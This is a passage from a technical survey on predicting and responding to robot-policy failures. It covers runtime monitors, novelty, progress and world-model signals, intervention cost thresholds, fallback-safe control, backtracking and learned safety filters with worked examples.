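An engineer without recordings of failures can measure how unusual a run looks. FAIL-Detect, the method from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, scores how much the current data differ from data from successful runs. FIPER, another monitor from 2025, combines how unusual the camera image is with how much the possible actions differ from each other.

FIPER measures novelty with two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on data from successful runs. The novelty score is the second network's error, which is usually larger on an unfamiliar image. To measure disagreement, FIPER has the policy generate many action plans from the same image (32 in the tests by *ReAP*) and computes their entropy. The entropy is low if the plans all move the arm toward the same cup and high if they move it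 in different directions. Successful runs again provide the thresholds. Generating the extra plans increased the time per decision from 67 ms to 225 ms with the VLA policy π₀.₅.

A cheaper check compares each plan with the previous one. Many policies plan more actions than they execute before planning again. If a policy plans ten actions and executes five, the last five actions of the old plan cover the same steps as the first five of the new one. Ma and colleagues measure the average distance between them,

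cₜ = (1/5) · Σ ‖ aₜ₋₁,₅₊ⱼ − aₜ,ⱼ ‖, for j = 1 to 5,

where aₜ,ⱼ is the j-th action in the plan made at decision t. STAC, the part of Sentinel that detects erratic failures, uses the same overlap but samples several plans.

This distance is large when successive plans contradict each other, but it stays small when the arm keeps repeating the same bad grasp. In the runs that Ma and colleagues recorded, the policy π₀ often failed through repeated grasps, while its variant π₀-FAST more often made large swinging motions. A version of STAC that needs only one plan per decision separated failing from normal steps on new tasks with an AUROC of 0.84 for π₀-FAST, but only 0.64 for π₀. An engineer should therefore check how a policy fails before choosing this signal.

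### Judging progress

An arm may repeat the same grasp without advancing the task, even when the images look familiar and the plans are consistent. Sentinel uses a vision-language model to detect this. Robometer, a similar but newer model with four billion parameters, estimates task progress as a number. *ReAP* used it as a monitor, estimating progress every four frames from eight frames sampled from the run so far. The monitor raised an alarm if progress fell below a band computed from successful runs. With the policy OpenVLA, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.74, the same as ReAP's own detector, which evaluates single images. Robometer took 109 ms per estimate and the detector 10 ms. Robometer also gave some failed runs high progress scores, possibly because it missed small visual details.

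Bhardwaj and colleagues instead estimate progress from the activations of π₀.₅. In a successful run of T steps, the fraction of the task remaining at step t is 1 − t/T. They train a linear probe to predict this fraction, which requires no failed runs. The monitor compares the probe's output ẑₜ with the fraction that would remain in a run of average length μ:

sₜ = ẑₜ − (1 − t/μ).

Suppose successful runs take 200 steps on average, so half the task should remain at step 100. If the probe's output at that step is 80% remaining, the score is 0.3, which means the arm is about 60 steps behind schedule.

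This formula makes early alarms almost impossible. The remaining fraction is at most 1, so the score can hardly exceed t/μ. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor in this example would raise no alarm in the first 60 steps even if the arm never moved. In simulation, with false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the monitor had detected none of the failures after a quarter of the run, 19% after half and 64% by the end. A version of SAFE with a recurrent network, which was also trained on failed runs, had detected 11%, 37% and 72% at the same points.

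### World-model predictions given the planned actions

The other signals come from the present image, the policy or the progress so far. Foresight, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, also predicts what the next actions will do. Each time the policy produces a plan, a pretrained video encoder compresses the last eight frames. A predictor uses these encodings and the planned actions to predict the latent state that follows, a list of 1,408 numbers. A small Transformer then computes a risk score from the sequence of predicted states since the start of the run. It learns from the final outcomes of runs, with training weighted towards early detection.

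The Transformer's access to the whole sequence is essential. When Zhang and colleagues tested a network that scored each expected latent state separately, its AUROC on real robots was between 0.50 and 0.59, close to chance, while the Transformer's was between 0.79 and 0.93. This would make sense if the same scene can be normal at one stage of a task and a failure at another.

ReAP uses a simpler forecast. It first trains a detector that compresses the current image into a latent state and assigns that state a risk. A second network predicts the latent state after the next planned actions, usually ten, and the same detector scores the predicted state's risk. An alarm goes off if either the current or the predicted risk is too high.

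To check whether the forecast depends on the plan, *ReAP* replaced the planned actions with actions from another run of the same task. With OpenVLA, this lowered the predictor's balanced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.67. With π₀, forecasting further ahead did not help. Horizons from 1 to 30 steps all gave a balanced accuracy of about 0.83, and the average alarm time hardly changed. Forecasts of this kind mainly help to judge the next movement and do not extend over a task that lasts hundreds of steps.

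### Results on tasks of different lengths

Zhang and colleagues tested Foresight on three simulated benchmarks. LIBERO-Long has tabletop tasks, such as putting two items in a basket. ManiSkill-Long has tasks with at least eight steps, such as stacking six cubes. In BEHAVIOR-1K, a mobile robot moves around a house to do tasks such as taking hot dogs from the refrigerator and cooking them in the microwave. The table shows balanced accuracy. The "task alone" column is for a hypothetical program that ignores the robot and predicts failure on every task with a failure rate above 50%.

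| Benchmark | Average steps | Decisions per run | Task alone | Best earlier monitor | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 49 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 93 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 427 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The decline from 0.94 to 0.78 does not measure the effect of length alone, because the robots, policies, tasks and mix of outcomes also differ. In the LIBERO-Long recordings, the policy succeeded in all 50 attempts to put cream cheese and butter in a basket but in only one of 50 attempts to put two pots on a stove. A monitor that recognises the task can therefore predict many outcomes from the first frame. For BEHAVIOR-1K, Zhang and colleagues collected equal numbers of successes and failures for each task, so the task alone does not predict the outcome. Foresight's advantage over the task-only program is largest on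 the longest benchmark.

A balanced accuracy of 0.78 is still modest. It could mean, for example, that the monitor misses 22% of failures and raises a false alarm in 22% of successful runs. On BEHAVIOR-1K, its lead over the best earlier monitor, SAFE with a recurrent network, is 0.14 in balanced accuracy but only 0.04 in AUROC (0.76 against 0.72), which does not depend on the alarm threshold. On ManiSkill-Long, the lead of 0.03 is smaller than the variation between test splits.

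On real robots, Foresight had the highest AUROC in three of four settings. With a small ReactorX arm, it reached 0.93, 0.87 and 0.79 for three policies, though a novelty detector did slightly better on the last, with 0.82. With a Franka arm picking up three toys, Foresight reached 0.89 and FAIL-Detect 0.88, but there were only 44 runs. Each run lasted between about 1,100 and 1,700 steps, so no real-robot test matched the length of BEHAVIOR-1K.

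Foresight does not need the policy's activations, so a monitor trained on one policy can be applied to another without retraining. A monitor trained on runs of π₀.₅ had an AUROC of 0.94 on the smaller policy ACT, but one trained on ACT had an AUROC of only 0.56 on π₀.₅, which is close to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because π₀.₅ recovers from mistakes in ways that ACT rarely does. For example, after missing a toy lion, π₀.₅ may pick up the banana first and then return for the lion. A monitor trained on ACT's runs may classify such recoveries as failures.

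### Finding the moment of failure

Two papers from 2026 try to teach monitors when a failure starts. Park and colleagues use only final outcomes. Their first training loss compares the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one:

max(0, m − max sₜ(failed) + max sₜ(successful)).

The loss is zero once the failed run's peak is higher by at least the margin m. Only the peak has to be high, so the good grasp of the carrot can keep a low score. The second loss treats the step with the sharpest rise in score as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that step above the average before it. Park and colleagues report that these estimated starts are close to the annotated ones. Their method's balanced accuracy was up to 11.7% higher than that of the strongest earlier classifier.

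FailureSpot combines automatic labels with a small number of human ones. It first trains a detector on labels computed from the disagreement between successive plans and the size of the movements. It then selects the runs where the detector's predictions are least certain, and a person marks the start of failure in those. The experiments used human labels for 15% of the runs, about 20 in total from three tasks, and tested the detector on seven other tasks.

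With π₀, the detector separated failing from normal steps on these new tasks with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for SAFE. The automatic labels alone gave 0.31, which is worse than chance. They count large, inconsistent movements as signs of failure, but π₀ often fails by steadily repeating a grasp. Training on them first still helped, since a network trained only on a similar number of human labels reached 0.62. The detector probably learned useful features in that first stage despite the poor labels.

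The gain was small with π₀-FAST and absent with OpenVLA. For OpenVLA, FailureSpot's AUROC on new tasks was 0.63 or 0.67, depending on the network, while the best version of SAFE scored 0.68. When judging whole runs, the two FailureSpot networks scored 0.50 and 0.56, close to chance. One possible reason, according to Ma and colleagues, is that OpenVLA plans only one action at a time, so successive plans do not overlap.

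### Does the alarm come before the failure?

An alarm predicts a failure if it goes off before the failure starts. If it goes off later, it only detects the failure. Detection can still be useful, since an arm that missed a grasp can try again without waiting for the time limit, but it comes too late to keep coffee from spilling. Balanced accuracy counts both kinds of alarm as correct, even an alarm on the last frame of a failed run.

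*ReAP* compared alarm times with the start of failure on LIBERO-Long. In the table, a positive lead means the average alarm came before the failure started. Leads are percentages of the run's length and include only detected failures. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the paper's detection rates and balanced accuracies.

| Monitor | OpenVLA: failures detected | OpenVLA: false alarms | OpenVLA: lead | π₀: failures detected | π₀: false alarms | π₀: lead |
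|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 81% | 27% | +8.1% | 78% | 5% | +4.5% |
| SAFE (simple network) | 49% | 12% | −5.0% | 84% | 11% | −1.9% |
| FIPER | 68% | 7% | −48.7% | 85% | 12% | −17.7% |
| FAIL-Detect | 30% | 24% | −7.4% | 84% | 12% | −9.7% |
| STAC | – | – | – | 94% | 78% | +7.6% |

A detector's lead time is hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate. STAC raises an alarm in 78% of successful runs, so many of its early alarms in failed runs may be accidental too. ReAP's result with π₀ is better evidence of prediction, because its alarms come early and only 5% of successful runs have a false alarm. With OpenVLA, part of ReAP's longer lead time may also come from accidental alarms.

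Even the π₀ result is uncertain. A failed run had 535 frames, so a lead of 4.5% is about 24 frames. A vision-language model estimated when each failure started, first from every 25th frame and then from every third frame around its first estimate. If its estimates were typically 25 frames late, the lead would disappear. FailureSpot uses human annotations and also reports alarms before the failure started, but it compares only averages. If half the alarms came 100 steps early and half came 80 steps late, the average would still be 10 steps early.

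Another way to test prediction is to give the predictor only the first part of each run. Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) did this in *VLA-Scope*, using OpenVLA on short simulated tasks of at most 220 actions. They changed the conditions in seven ways, such as moving the camera or rewording the instruction, and recorded 1,400 runs. Their predictor combines the type of change, statistics of the robot's movements and an average of the policy's activations. On tasks left out of training, its AUROC for the final outcome was 0.69 after 10 actions, 0.77 after 30 and 0.85 after 60, compared with 0.81 for SAFE after 60. Some robots may already have made their decisive mistake by then, so the later figures partly measure detection of past mistakes as well as prediction.

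In one run, the robot's movements looked normal at step 60, and the predicted risk was 42%. From about step 68 the arm barely moved, and the robot never finished the task. The early frames may not have contained the information needed to predict this. False alarms also accumulated. At step 60, 12.5% of the eventually successful runs had a predicted risk of at least 50%, but 51% had reached that level at some point by then. A robot that stopped at the first such score would interrupt about half of its successful runs within 60 actions.

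### New tasks and changed conditions

Novelty detectors have trouble with new tasks, which are unfamiliar even when the robot performs them correctly. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained monitors on three of six simulated tasks and tested them on the other three, repeating this for all 20 possible splits. The table compares these monitors' AUROC for whole runs with that of monitors trained on all six tasks.

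| Signal | Trained on all tasks | Tested on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of activations (FAIL-Detect) | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Novelty of images (FIPER) | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Disagreement among sampled actions (FIPER) | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Activations with outcome labels (SAFE, simple network) | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Progress read from activations | 0.91 | 0.90 |

These tasks were new to the monitors, but the policy had trained on all of them. Its activations may therefore have been more informative than they would be on a task new to both.

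On the real arm, the progress monitor separated failing from normal steps on new tasks with an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for FAIL-Detect. But the results for individual tasks are unreliable. For pouring coffee beans, the AUROC was 0.26 when training included the task and 0.84 when it did not. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the low value to random spills that cover only a few pixels, but the spills would not explain why leaving the task out of training helped. With 20 runs per task, chance could account for much of the difference.

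Other tests on new tasks were less encouraging. ReAP's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA fell from 0.77 to 0.68 on three LIBERO-Long tasks left out of training, even though the threshold could be set using successful runs of those tasks. A simple novelty detector reached 0.66.

To handle changed conditions, *SAFECAST* extends SAFE by adding runs with distracting objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions to both training and calibration. It reports the F1 score, this time counting failures as the positive class, averaged over nine alarm thresholds. The score rose from 0.71 to 0.75 for π₀ in simulation and from 0.75 to 0.81 for π₀-FAST on a real arm. For π₀ on the real arm, it rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but a program that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73. The average includes thresholds that an engineer would reject, so a well-chosen threshold could do better. The extra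 runs help only with the kinds of change they contain, and *SAFECAST* notes that they do not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary shifts.

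## Deciding when to act on a prediction and what to do

A 3% chance of failure may justify slowing a robot down but not calling an engineer. The right threshold for each response depends on how bad the failure would be, how much time and money the response takes, and how often the response works.

### When intervening pays

Let p be the chance that the robot fails if nobody intervenes, C the cost of a failure, K the cost of the response, and e the chance that the response prevents a failure. Without a response, the expected cost is pC. With one, the robot pays K and still fails with probability p(1 − e), so the expected cost is K + p(1 − e)C. Intervening is cheaper when

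p · e · C > K, or p > K/(eC).

If a crash is 100 times as bad as a stop and braking prevents 80% of crashes, the car should brake when the predicted risk of a crash exceeds 1/(0.8 × 100) = 1.25%. It should therefore brake at a predicted risk of 1.5%, even though it would have been safe without braking in 98.5% of such cases.

Few predictors are accurate enough for a threshold this low. Even after calibration, Mao and colleagues' single-image network had an average error of 0.9 percentage points on the racing car at 180 steps, almost as large as the threshold. An engineer can instead try different score thresholds on held-out runs and keep the one with the lowest overall loss.

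The rule compares acting now with never acting, but a robot can sometimes wait for a better prediction. Suppose in half a second it will be certain whether the car is about to crash, but braking then will prevent only 50% of crashes. The expected loss from waiting is p(1 + 50) = 51p, while the expected loss from braking now is 1 + 20p. Braking now is better only if p is above 1/31, or about 3.2%.

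A response can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. If this happens to a share d of those runs, the condition becomes

p · e · C > K + (1 − p) · d · C.

With d = 1%, the threshold in the first example rises from 1.25% to 2.5%.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in language-model agents in *The Intervention Paradox*. If the response uses no resources and all failures are equally bad, adding a monitor helps when p > d/(e + d). Here p is the share of all tasks that fail without the monitor, e is the share of those failures that the monitor and its response together prevent, and d is the share of otherwise successful tasks that they cause to fail. The failure predictor had an AUROC of 0.94, but on a question-answering benchmark its interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38.5% or lower.

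In a 50-task pilot on simulated household tasks, another agent failed 89% of the time. The interventions rescued about 12% of failures and ruined about 56% of successes, so intervening should help when the failure rate is above 82%, as it was here. In the full test, intervening raised success by 2.8 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before using a monitor. The same arithmetic applies to robots, although a pilot with few successes gives only a rough estimate of d, the share of successes that interventions ruin.

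### When most alarms are false

Suppose a robot fails in 1% of its runs, and its monitor raises an alarm in 90% of failing runs and 5% of the others. In 10,000 runs, the monitor would raise about 585 alarms, and only 90 of them, or about 15%, would come from failing runs.

These alarms can still be worth acting on. With the costs above, responding to all of them costs 585 and prevents 72 crashes that would have cost 7,200. If each response took a person's time and cost 20 instead of 1, the total would be 11,700, more than the crashes would have cost.

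Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, derive a lower limit on the share of real alarms. They calibrate one threshold to keep the false-alarm rate at or below α and to catch at least a share β of failures no later than their start. If a share π of runs fails, at least

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

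of the alarms are real. For α = 20% and β = 35%, this came to 71% in their simulated tests, but more than half of the runs in those tests failed. On a robot that fails in 1% of runs, the same α and β would guarantee only 1.7%. The method also found no threshold that met both targets in 7 of the 14 test set-ups. It then returns none, which at least warns the engineer before the robot goes into use.

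### Stopping safely, or landing

Stopping is the simplest response, but the robot must be able to stop safely from wherever it is when the alarm goes off. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) builds this requirement into model predictive control (MPC), which replans a short sequence of actions at every step. The controller always plans both a sequence that continues the task and a fallback that relies only on sensors that still work if the camera's neural network fails. The fallback ends in a recovery set, a group of states in which a simple policy can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The controller chooses only actions that keep such a fallback possible.

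Sinha and colleagues tested their method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The network that estimates the aircraft's position had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but in the tests it could start to rain or snow during a run. The fallback was to brake to a halt. With a 10% limit on the risk, no aircraft left the runway. When the researchers simulated how the stopped runs would have continued, over 80% failed. The other stops were unnecessary, and the method cannot resume the task after a stop.

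A flying robot can't just stop, because it needs somewhere to land. In another simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land, while its vision could fail at any time. Its fallback was a simpler controller that used only orientation and velocity. The drone made sure it could still land on the near side, and slowed down until it found a path that would let it land on the far side. A drone that planned its landing only after losing its vision came down on the road. When the task was to land, the fallback was to climb away. These demonstrations used a perfect monitor, so they test the planning but not the monitoring.

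The same approach would suit a walking robot, which can fall if it freezes mid-step and so needs to reach a stable stance first. The four-legged robot of Ju and colleagues had an average of 0.5 to 0.6 seconds of warning, so it would need a stance it could reach in that time. A car on a motorway may need to reach the hard shoulder, since stopping in its lane could cause a collision from behind.

### Slowing down to gain time

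Choosing the right fallback can take longer than the robot has. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a system named AESOP. A fast program compares what a drone sees with what it saw on earlier normal flights. If something is unusual, the program raises an alarm, and a slower language model decides whether to continue or to land at one of several sites. While the model is deciding, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach all the sites available at the time of the alarm, which usually makes it slow down.

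In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the site chosen by the language model every time. The earlier fallback-safe method, which ignores the delay, did so in 23% of cases, and planning a landing only after detecting danger did so in 15%. The test did not measure whether the model's choice was right. In a separate test on written descriptions of unusual scenes, GPT-4 was right 90% of the time about whether the aircraft needed to respond.

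The simulations allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer. In timing tests with the physical drone's computer, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average, and a smaller model took 3.1 seconds. At its average speed of 2.5 m/s, the simulated drone would travel 47 metres in 18.9 seconds. Newer models may be faster, but the guarantee always requires an upper limit on the delay, not just an average.

In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) run a drone's slow models before anything goes wrong. During normal flight, one model looks for landing places (5.8 seconds) and another lists possible dangers (3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model). After an alarm, the drone only has to check locations against that list (about 0.01 seconds) and plan a route (1.3 seconds on average). It still needs to stay safe while it plans the route. The method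 handles only fixed destinations, and Ganai and colleagues leave moving ones, such as a gap in the next lane of traffic, to future work.

### Calling a person

A person can handle situations that no programmed fallback covers, but needs time to understand them. If a remote operator takes five seconds to react, the race car needs a warning 124 frames ahead, including its stopping time. This is between the horizons of 60 and 180 frames, at which Mao and colleagues' best predictors missed 17% and 35% of hazards. It is safer for the car to brake first and call the operator once it has stopped, because the operator's reaction time then only delays the car. A drone could hover while it waits, if its battery and position estimate allow.

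False alarms also take up the operator's time. Suppose one person looks after 20 robots, each completing six runs an hour, with the alarm rates from the earlier example. The operator gets about seven alarms an hour, and one of them is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to resolve, they fill more than half of the operator's time, and some will arrive while the operator is busy with another robot.

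Handing over is easier when the robot can wait. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes KnowNo, a method for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. A language model proposes next steps, and a threshold set by conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones. If more than one step remains, the robot asks a person to choose. KnowNo reached the requested success rates with 10% to 24% less human help than methods that don't guarantee a success rate. Its guarantee assumes that the person always gives the right answer.

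### Trying again

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) tested automatic retries in simulation with three VLA policies. Like SAFE, the method estimates the chance of failure from the policy's activations. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the arm reverses its recent movements, for example the last 50 steps, and opens the gripper if it backs up past the point where it grasped an object. The unchanged policy then tries again from there. The table shows the results on LIBERO-Long.

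| Policy | Success without backtracking | Success with backtracking | Net reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π₀-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| π₀.₅ | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

Both versions had the same time limit, so the gains do not come from extra time. However, Landeg and Tambe chose the settings using three of the five sets of test runs. On the other two sets, π₀.₅ gained 0.7 points instead of 1.6, while the gains for the other two policies hardly changed.

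Backtracking helped less on shorter tasks and sometimes made results slightly worse. On one group of short tasks, π₀.₅ already succeeded in 99.2% of runs, so turning 1% of those successes into failures would lower the success rate even if backtracking rescued every run that would otherwise fail.

The response mattered as much as the threshold. With π₀.₅ on LIBERO-Long and an alarm threshold of 90%, going back exactly 50 steps raised the success rate by 0.8 points. Going back until the predicted risk fell, for at most 150 steps, lowered the success rate by 1.9 points. Landeg and Tambe suggest that long retreats may use up too much of the time limit.

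On recorded data, lowering the threshold from 99% to 90% raised the share of failing runs caught from 80% to 96%, and the false-alarm rate from 2.0% to 6.1%. In the sample of 2,772 runs, the lower threshold caught about 22 more failures and raised about 108 more false alarms. It makes sense only if retreating rarely ruins a run that would have succeeded.

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that π₀.₅ recovered from intermediate mistakes without help in 31% of cases, ACT in 6% and SmolVLA in 3%. The counts are small (ACT recovered in 2 of 31 cases), but the differences suggest that a good threshold for intervening with one policy may interrupt another too often. Backtracking cannot undo a spill, so the robot has to act before one happens.

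### Choosing another action

One way to act earlier is to generate several plans and carry out the one with the lowest predicted risk. This works only if the forecasts depend on the planned actions, which the shuffled-action tests can check, and if at least one of the plans is good. Plans generated from the same image may all contain the same mistake.

Wang and colleagues point out that a planner tends to choose actions for which the model's predictions are too optimistic. Suppose ten candidate plans each have a true risk of 5%, but their predicted risks vary randomly between 1% and 9%. If the robot picks the plan with the lowest predicted risk, that prediction will usually be near 1%, although the true risk is still 5%. An engineer should therefore calibrate the predictor on plans chosen this way, not on typical plans. Learned safety filters, which replace individual actions, have the same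 problem when they search for the action with the best score.

### Matching the response to the type of failure

A robot can detect a problem without having a useful response. The filter that detected overheating wax, for example, left the pan on the hotplate. Similarly, trying again doesn't help if the arm keeps reaching for the wrong object.

In *ReCoVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a separate recovery policy in simulation for each known type of failure. While the robot works, a vision-language model checks five images, taken 15 seconds apart, for these failures. If it recognises one, the matching recovery policy adds corrections to the VLA policy's actions. Otherwise, the VLA policy continues alone.

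The method raised the average success rate in simulation from 36.7% to 66.7% on three tasks, including sorting vegetables, with 20 trials each. On a physical robot, it reached 61.7% without further training. The order of rewards during training was important, because success in simulation reached only 48.3% when the recovery policy could earn a reward for moving towards the target before it had grasped the object. The method responds to failures that are already visible, so it can pick up a dropped can but is unlikely to prevent the drop.

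To respond before a failure happens, the robot would have to predict the type of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues trained a monitor to predict this from the activations of a VLA policy. The types include missed grasps, acting on the wrong object and placing an object incorrectly. The monitor learns from the part of each failed run before the failure starts. The table shows its balanced accuracy, which gives every type equal weight.

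| Setting | Number of types | Tasks seen in training | New tasks | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 7 | 34% | 26% | 14% |
| Physical arm | 5 | 54% | 22% | 20% |

These results are for the moment of the first alarm, which can come after the failure has started, so they are not purely predictions. They also leave out failures without an alarm. On new tasks with the physical arm, the monitor was barely better than chance. That test used only eight tasks and 254 failures, more than half of them missed grasps, so the result for rarer types of failure is uncertain.

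Choosing a recovery by the predicted type of failure can work less often than trying again if the predictions are too inaccurate. Suppose, hypothetically, that a recovery works 60% of the time when it matches the failure and 10% of the time when it doesn't, and that trying again works 30% of the time. If the failure type is predicted with 26% accuracy, choosing a recovery by predicted type works 0.26 × 60% + 0.74 × 10% = 23% of the time, which is worse than trying again. The accuracy would have to exceed 40% for the type-specific recoveries to work more often.

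A ranked list of types is more useful. On new simulated tasks, the correct type was among the monitor's top three 60% of the time, compared with 43% by chance. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest responding to the most dangerous of the three. They show individual runs in which a correction based on the predicted type led to success, but did not measure how often this works.

### Adapting and retraining

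Engineers can use repeated alarms to find where the controller needs more training data. Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor trains in 6.8 seconds, and labeling a failed run automatically costs about one cent. Collecting the failures needed to retrain a monitor takes longer. Landeg and Tambe ran π₀.₅ 14,000 times in simulation to obtain 676 failures.

Some controllers adapt while the robot runs. Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026), in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, update the controller's world model after every observation. They measure surprise as −log p, where p is the model's predicted probability density for the observed sensor readings. Greater surprise widens the safety margins, and a limit on each update keeps the model from changing too abruptly. They report that, in simulation, the controller recovers quickly from sudden changes.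 However, they say the model adapts faster when surprise is high, but their proof of the limit requires the permitted step size to shrink as surprise grows. The proof also assumes that the model's estimation error stays bounded during adaptation, which is hard to ensure after a sudden fault.

Interventions can also corrupt the data for retraining. Suppose the race car enters a bend too fast, and the monitor always makes it brake in time. If the engineer labels these runs "safe" and retrains the predictor on them, the predictor will learn that entering this bend fast is safe. The monitor will then no longer trigger braking, and the car will leave the track. The engineer should either treat the outcome without braking as unknown or train the predictor to estimate safety with the fallback active, which is a different target.

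### How interventions change calibration

If an alarm ends the run, error rates measured in calibration runs without interventions still apply, because the robot moves exactly as it did in those runs until the first alarm. If the run continues after an alarm, those rates no longer hold. For example, Landeg and Tambe's arm can retreat several times in one run. After the first retreat, an object may lie somewhere unusual, and the task is behind schedule. A monitor that compares progress with the average run could then raise another alarm even if the second attempt is going well.

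The fallback-safe controller changes the robot's behaviour even before the first alarm, because it avoids states from which no fallback is possible. In Sinha and colleagues' analysis, the limit on missed perception faults grows by the total variation distance between the calibration distribution and the distribution in use when the fault occurs.

To avoid this loss, they calibrated with the complete controller running. In 100 simulated runs, the true error of the position estimate, rather than the monitor, triggered the fallback. Until its first alarm, a later run follows the same rules as the calibration runs, so the guarantee applies to it as long as the mix of weather and other conditions stays the same. Calibrating this way on a physical robot requires an independent measurement of the true position, such as from an overhead camera.

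Once the robot is in regular use and responds to its alarms, its records no longer show which alarms were right. If failures do little harm, as with a missed grasp, the engineer can make the robot ignore a random 5% of alarms and count each of these cases 20 times. With the 585 alarms from the earlier example, the robot would ignore about 29 and fail after four or five of them, so the estimate would be rough. For crashes, the engineer would have to do this in a simulator.

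## Overriding unsafe actions with a learned safety filter

Stopping, retreating and calling a person all interrupt the task. A safety filter can instead replace a single unsafe action and return control to the robot's controller at the next step. Before each action, the filter must check whether the robot could still stay safe after taking it. Learned filters usually check this with a safety value function.

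### The safety value

The safety value V(z), already described as a possible target for a predictor, is the worst safety margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can from now on. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the formal definition: for each possible policy, take the lowest margin over all future steps, then choose the policy for which this lowest margin is highest. The result satisfies

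V(z) = min{ l(z), maxₐ V(z′) },

where l(z) is the present margin and z′ the next state.

Suppose a race car has four possible states, and the margin is its distance from the edge of the track in metres. On the straight, the car can brake or keep its speed. If it enters the bend slowly, it can continue safely indefinitely, but if it enters fast, it slides off whatever it does. Working backwards from the last states gives the values.

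| State | Margin l | What can follow | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the track | −0.2 | Stays off | −0.2 |
| Fast in the bend | 0.5 | Off the track | min{0.5, −0.2} = −0.2 |
| Slow in the bend | 0.3 | Stays slow in the bend | 0.3 |
| On the straight | 0.8 | Slow or fast in the bend | min{0.8, max{0.3, −0.2}} = 0.3 |

The fast car is further from the edge than the slow one, but its value is negative because no action can keep it safe. If the controller proposes holding speed on the straight, the filter computes a value of −0.2 for the next state and brakes instead.

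The value of each state includes the value of the next one, which includes the one after that, so checking a single action covers the whole future and nobody has to choose a horizon. The filter doesn't need to forecast the controller beyond the proposed action, because it can take over at any later step. As long as the next state has a positive value, some action from there keeps the value positive, and the filter can substitute that action if the controller proposes one that doesn't. An engineer can therefore retrain the controller and keep the same filter.

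In exchange, the method assumes that the failure classifier that supplies l is right, the world model predicts the effects of actions correctly, and the fallback policy finds the safest action. The latent state must also contain the relevant information, because a filter can only distinguish situations that the encoder represents differently, as Mootz and colleagues found in their maze.

In practice the horizon is not quite unlimited. For the slow car in the bend, the equation reads V = min{0.3, V}, which is true of every number up to 0.3. To get a unique answer, learned filters use

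V(z) = (1 − γ)·l(z) + γ·min{ l(z), maxₐ V(z′) },

with a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The only solution for the slow car is now 0.3, but distant failures count for less. Suppose a car keeps a margin of 0.5 for n more steps and then unavoidably leaves the track, with a margin of −0.2. Its discounted value is 0.5 − 0.7γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive if the failure is 34 or more steps away, or 1.7 seconds at 20 frames per second.

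Engineers can compensate by requiring a value above a positive threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter would flag the doomed car up to 124 steps ahead. It would also block the slow car from driving through the bend, because that car's value is exactly 0.3.

### Intervening at the last moment

A least-restrictive filter allows the controller's action whenever the predicted next state has a value above the threshold. Otherwise it uses the fallback policy's action, which has the highest value. The filter intervenes as rarely as possible, but it does so late and with the most protective action available, even if a gentler one would also have been safe.

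Model-predictive shielding checks actions by simulation, without a value function. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced a version that simulates one step of the learned controller, followed by up to N steps of a fixed backup policy. The robot takes the learned controller's action only if the simulated backup reaches a safe resting state without a violation on the way. Otherwise, the robot follows the backup policy, which the previous check showed to work.

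For example, a race car at 3 m/s might need 1.5 metres to stop, ignoring reaction delay. At 20 frames per second, it moves 15 cm per step. If the edge is 1.7 metres ahead, the car will have 1.55 metres left after the controller's next action, so the shield allows the action. If the edge is 1.6 metres ahead, only 1.45 metres would remain, so the shield brakes now, and the car can stop 10 cm short of the edge. The car may not stop completely, because the controller regains control as soon as its next action passes the check.

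The shield has to look ahead only as far as the backup needs to reach safety, which is about 20 steps for this car. Bastani proved that the robot then stays safe indefinitely if it starts in a safe resting state, the equations of motion are known and deterministic, and perception is accurate. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extended the method to random disturbances with a known distribution, where the guarantees hold with high probability.

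A shield can be more cautious than necessary because it checks each action against only one backup. If the car could steer around an obstacle but its backup only brakes, the shield blocks actions that a perfect safety value would allow. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and Rahmani, 2024) points out that such backups often hinder the task because they don't account for it. Its method plans a recovery that also makes progress on the task, and uses the learned controller to estimate the reward beyond the planner's short horizon.

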